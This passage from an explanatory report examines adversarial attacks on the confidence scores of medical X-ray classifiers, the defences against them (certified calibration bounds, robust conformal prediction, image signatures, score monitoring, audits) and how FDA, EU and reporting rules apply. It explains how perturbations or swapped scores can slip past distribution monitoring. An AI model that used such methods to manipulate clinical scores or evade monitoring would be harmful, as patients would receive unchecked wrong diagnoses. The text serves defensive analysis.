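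The sensitivity term has a different weakness: CalCErt measures how steeply confidence changes at the unaltered image and assumes the same slope nearby. But the softmax is almost flat near 1 and gets steeper as confidence falls. Suppose an X-ray scores 0.99 and a perturbation reduces the gap between its two logits by 3. Extrapolating from the slope at 0.99 gives a score of 0.96, but the score actually falls to 0.83. The estimate can therefore be most misleading for the high-scoring cases a clinic accepts.

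The bound also covers only cases far enough from the edges of their group that the perturbation can't move them out. In the example, the margin is 0.15 at each edge, so a group has to be more than 0.30 wide to contain any covered cases, and a group 0.1 wide would contain none.

A bound of 0.30 is too loose for most clinical decisions. If a group's average confidence were 0.95, its accuracy could be as low as 65%, so the clinic couldn't tell from the bound whether 5% or 35% of the answers were wrong. Collecting 2,000 cases instead of 200 would lower the bound only to 0.23. In the tests on familiar data, the average difference between the bound and the measured gap was about 0.3 to 0.5 for the two smaller transformers. Fillioux and colleagues describe the method as an exploratory first step.

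### Attack-resistant conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of diagnoses that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. An attack can push the true diagnosis off the list or make the list too long to be useful. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the second kind of attack.

One defence is to list every diagnosis that might have qualified before an attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) explains how provable limits on score changes preserve the guarantee. Suppose a clinic lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15, and an attacker can move a probability by at most 0.07. To allow for an attack, the clinic has to list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.67 for pneumonia, 0.24 for fluid around the lung and 0.09 for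 healthy then gets all three labels, so the list doesn't help the doctor choose between them.

Smoothing can provide the limits but usually requires many noisy copies of each image. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a method that needs only one. The method's guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it holds on average over the random noise rather than for each fixed choice of noise.

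Qian and Xing (2025) take a simpler approach in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*. They attack the calibration images before setting the cut-off. The attack lowers the probabilities given to the true diagnoses, so the cut-off falls and the lists get longer. If new images face the same kind and strength of attack, the usual guarantee applies again.

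A clinic can't know in advance how strong an attack will be, so Qian and Xing looked for a range of attack strengths over which the lists contained the true label close to the target of 90% of the time (88–92%). Calibrating with a stronger attack moved this range towards stronger attacks. Adversarial training made the lists substantially shorter. The tests used everyday photographs and handwritten digits, and both the calibration attack and the test attack altered each image in a single step. An attacker who refined the perturbation over many steps could remove the true label from the list more often.

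Guarantees also depend on how the perturbation is measured. One earlier smoothing method's guarantee covers perturbations whose total size is limited. In Qian and Xing's preliminary trials, that method missed its target when the attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255.

### Checks outside the model

A scanner can attach a digital signature to each image, a code computed from the file with a secret key. If anyone changes even one pixel afterwards, the signature no longer matches, and the hospital's software can refuse the image. This would stop attacks on images in the archive or network. It wouldn't stop a doctor from choosing the most favourable photograph, or an operator from changing the model. Compression also breaks a signature, so the software has to check the original file before it is compressed.

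The clinic can also monitor the distribution of its confidence scores, which would reveal an attack that raised or lowered all of them. But an attacker can swap the scores of 40 wrong answers with those of 40 right ones, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

Doctors already read the deferred cases, so comparing their diagnoses with the classifier's labels takes little extra work. After the swap, the classifier's error rate on those cases falls from 42% to 22%. The clinic might mistake this drop for an improvement unless it knew that errors had moved into the accepted group.

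Doctors can check for those errors directly by auditing a random sample of accepted cases. Suppose they reread 200 of the 800 accepted X-rays and the clinic investigates if at least nine are wrong. With the normal error rate of 2%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. After the swap, the error rate is 7% and the chance of an alarm is about 94%, provided the doctors recognise the errors.

| Attack on the X-ray clinic | Score monitoring | Errors among deferred cases | Audit of 200 accepted cases |
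|---|---|---|---|
| Every score lowered | Nothing accepted | Fall from 42% to 10% | No accepted cases to audit |
| Every score raised | Nothing deferred | No deferred cases | Error rate rises from 2% to 10% |
| 40 wrong answers swapped with 40 right ones | No change | Fall from 42% to 22% | Error rate rises from 2% to 7% |
| One patient's wrong answer raised | No visible change | No visible change | 25% chance of including the patient |

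The audit doubles the number of X-rays that doctors read, from 200 to 400. Spreading the 200 audits over 10,000 X-rays would add only 10% to their workload, but the attack could let through 400 extra errors before the audit was complete.

An alarm doesn't prove that an attack took place, because a new scanner or a change in patients can also trigger one. Emde and colleagues also point out that attackers could deliberately damage calibration to trigger an alarm and get a working model withdrawn. A clinic that keeps signed original images can run them through the classifier again to see whether altered images caused the alarm.

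That test can't expose an operator who changed the network itself. Confidential Guardian's cryptographic audit addresses this threat, provided its reference cases include the affected patients. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests extending such proofs to the training process, so that an outsider could verify how the operator built the model. Proofs about training still require substantially more computation than proofs about a finished model's outputs.

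## What do regulators and reporting standards ask for?

Regulators ask makers to validate a medical device's outputs and protect it from tampering. But neither the United States nor the European Union prescribes a calibration test for every confidence score, or a test of whether an attacker can change one. Most of the detailed US guidance isn't binding, and the most relevant European rule won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

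### Which American rules bind

The main American document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what makers should include when they apply to sell an AI device. Its recommendations are not legally binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that in October 2026 the agency made finalising the draft a top priority for the next 12 months, after giving it a lower priority on an earlier list. Makers can't simply ignore the draft, because the agency may ask for more information before it authorises a device.

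Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding requirements for makers of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet, and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Makers must list the software components, plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how to meet these requirements, but its recommendations aren't binding. The agency interprets the law broadly and treats even a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet.

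The FDA can also set binding conditions, called special controls, for a specific type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two orders that set them, one for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. The controls for that software address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA could also use special controls to require calibration tests for a type of device that displays confidence scores.

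### What the FDA asks about calibration and uncertainty

The draft uses "calibration" to mean both the routine adjustment of equipment by its users and the correction of a model's scores. The FDA asks makers to explain this correction and how they chose any thresholds. A maker could answer that request by describing temperature scaling, without showing that it worked.

The FDA also advises makers to validate every output in a way that suits its type. For a continuous score of a patient's disease risk, its examples include a calibration plot and a ROC curve, which shows how well the score ranks patients by risk. For a yes-or-no result, they include sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. An X-ray program that displays "pneumonia, 92%" produces both kinds of output, so on a strict reading its maker should validate the 92% separately, not only the label.

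A good predictive value doesn't show that a program's confidence scores are calibrated. The draft includes a sample public summary for an invented heart program whose positive results are correct 55% of the time. The summary reasonably omits calibration figures because the program gives users no score. But another program with the same predictive value could display an average confidence of 90% beside its positive results. It would be badly overconfident and could still meet the sample's 50% target for predictive value.

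Most of the uncertainty figures in the draft are confidence intervals, which show how precisely a study measured a device's performance. The invented program has a sensitivity of 84%, with an interval from 82.9% to 85%. A doctor can't tell from that narrow interval how likely one patient's result is to be wrong. The FDA also asks makers to describe, where applicable, the "statistical confidence level of predictions" in their public summaries, a phrase that could cover a confidence score.

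An FDA recommendation for image quality checks would also be useful for comparing devices that defer cases. A program that rejects poor images may actually be rejecting difficult ones, which makes its accuracy on the rest look better. The agency suggests reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating performance as if the model had got them all wrong. In the hypothetical X-ray clinic, the classifier is right on 784 of the 800 cases it decides, or 98%. Counting the 200 deferred cases as errors lowers that to 78%. This underestimates accuracy, but it stops a maker from improving the headline figure just by deferring more cases.

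### Poisoning and evasion

The FDA draft lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to AI devices. It suggests countering poisoning by checking the data for anomalies and using cryptographic hashes, which are codes computed from a file. A hash would reveal that an insider had relabelled the calibration cases after the maker computed it, but it wouldn't detect labels that were already false.

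Evasion means altering inputs to deceive a model, and the FDA's draft describes the result as "incorrect classifications". A confidence attack leaves the classification unchanged, so a maker could read this passage as not covering it, although the FDA presents its list of threats only as examples. The agency suggests adversarial training against evasion and asks makers to explain any loss of accuracy, but it doesn't mention that such training often makes confidence scores too low.

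The minimum security tests in the draft are fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing sends malformed inputs to a program to see whether it malfunctions. It would probably miss a confidence attack, because a slightly altered X-ray is still a well-formed file. In penetration testing, experts look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They could find the weakness behind a confidence attack if the maker asked them to attack the score.

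The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that makers analyse attacks that could harm several patients at once, as well as any function through which a security breach could affect safety, such as reporting diagnostic results. Using a confidence score to decide whether a doctor sees an X-ray would seem to be one of these functions.

The draft AI guidance also describes a precision study, which measures how much an output such as a probability varies across repeated tests of the same patient. The FDA notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to rotation, lighting and random noise. However, a score that is stable under random noise can still be easy to attack, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

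In a simple model where every pixel has the same influence, a change to n pixels designed to move the gap between two logits moves it about √n times as far as a random change of the same size. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 224 times as far. Suppose an attack widens the gap by 1.8, raising the confidence from 0.60 to 0.90. Random noise of the same size would typically move the gap by 0.008 and the confidence by only 0.002, so the device would look extremely stable in a noise test.

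### The European rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Makers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The article doesn't mention calibration, so a maker could report sensitivity and specificity instead.

The article's wording on security is broader than the FDA's description of evasion. Systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. A confidence score is an output, so on a plain reading this covers an outsider who changes the score without changing the label. Where appropriate, makers must also address data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article is less clear about insiders, because a doctor who submits the most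 favourable of several photographs, or a company that alters its own model, may not be an unauthorised third party.

The AI Act works alongside the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which already applies. An AI device is high-risk under the Act if the MDR requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The maker must then comply with both laws, but can combine the evidence and go through a single assessment. The MDR requires diagnostic devices to be accurate and stable enough for their purpose. It also requires software makers to follow the state of the art in risk management, information security and validation. The MDR doesn't specifically mention adversarial inputs or the calibration of a model's scores.

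European lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The law firm Freshfields notes that the technical standards that manufacturers need to demonstrate compliance were not going to be ready by the Act's original start date.

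### What researchers have to report

In 2024, Collins, Moons and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers about models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. Under the checklist, authors should name every measure they used to judge performance, and it lists calibration as an example. They should report the results with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients, and describe any recalibration and how the model performed afterwards. They should also state whether the model gives probabilities or categories, and explain how they chose any thresholds.

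The checklist sets no minimum performance, so a paper can report very poor calibration and still comply fully. This is reasonable for a reporting standard, since readers can use the reported results to judge the model themselves. The checklist has no item on adversarial attacks.

Researchers have often not reported calibration. A 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues found that 56 of 71 studies of clinical prediction models (79%) didn't address it, while 64 (90%) measured ranking with the AUROC. The review came out five years before TRIPOD+AI, so reporting may have improved since.

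It is harder to find out what the makers of authorised devices have tested. Muralidharan and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices in 2024 and found detailed performance results for only 46%. A missing result doesn't prove that a maker skipped the test, because makers can keep confidential information out of these summaries. Counting the summaries that mention calibration or adversarial testing could therefore greatly underestimate how many devices were tested.

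### Could a device with movable confidence pass?

Suppose a manufacturer shows that small image perturbations never change its X-ray classifier's labels. Suppose also that the classifier's confidence scores are well calibrated on ordinary images, but an attacker who can alter an image can set its score anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The table gives a plain reading of each requirement, not a ruling by any regulator or court.

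| Requirement | Binding in December 2026? | Could the device meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft: accuracy and calibration | No | Yes, because the tests use unaltered images |
| FDA draft: precision study | No | Probably, because random noise barely moves the score |
| FDA draft: protection from evasion | No | Yes, if the maker counts only wrong labels |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance: fuzz and penetration testing | No | Probably, unless testers attack the score |
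| Section 524B: reasonable assurance of security | Yes | Unclear |
| MDR: state-of-the-art information security | Yes | Unclear |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not for medical devices until August 2028 | Probably not, unless other safeguards keep attackers out |
| TRIPOD+AI | No, it is a reporting checklist | Yes |

The two "unclear" answers depend on how the score is used. If a doctor reads every X-ray and sees the score only as extra information, the maker can argue that changing the score would do little harm. That argument is much weaker if X-rays with high scores never reach a doctor. The maker might also argue that digital signatures keep altered images away from the classifier. Such signatures could satisfy even Article 15, which lets makers choose security measures that suit the circumstances and risks.

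Monitoring after sale might also miss an attack on confidence scores. In the FDA's sample summary, software recalculates the program's performance every six months and sends an email if the performance falls outside the expected range. If the software checks only the accuracy of the labels, an attack that changes only the confidence scores would not trigger an email.

### Why regulators leave the choice of test to makers

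The FDA does not require one set of tests for all devices, mainly because they differ too much. A calibration plot makes no sense for a program that gives no score, and repeated measurements could harm patients if each one involves radiation. The agency also scales its security advice to the risk. A thermometer that helps control a safety-critical machine needs many more protections than a simple one with no connections. In its cybersecurity guidance, the agency accepts several existing security frameworks to "preserve flexibility for manufacturers".

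A compulsory adversarial test could also give false reassurance. The compressed malaria classifier, for example, seemed fairly robust until researchers tested it with a stronger attack. If regulators had required only the weaker attack, manufacturers could have passed with a network that offered almost no protection.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It also warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, which have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the two risk criteria suit confidence scores well. A score used to decide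 whether a doctor sees a case should be tested more strictly than one shown beside an image the doctor is already reading.

Flexible rules let a maker choose tests its device will pass. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking every maker whose device uses a confidence threshold to report how often accepted answers are wrong and how far an attacker can move the confidence score. Makers could still choose how to measure both, but they would have to justify the strength of the attacks they used.

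In Europe, part of the dispute is whether the AI Act should cover medical devices at all. The European Commission proposed reforming the MDR in December 2025, and a parliamentary committee has kept most of that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at an industry conference also called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products.

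The TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. In *Medizinprodukte*, it criticises the member states' position on the reform for reducing independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, so it isn't neutral. Still, if medical devices did leave the Act and nothing replaced Article 15, an attack on a confidence score would fall under the MDR's much more general wording on information security.
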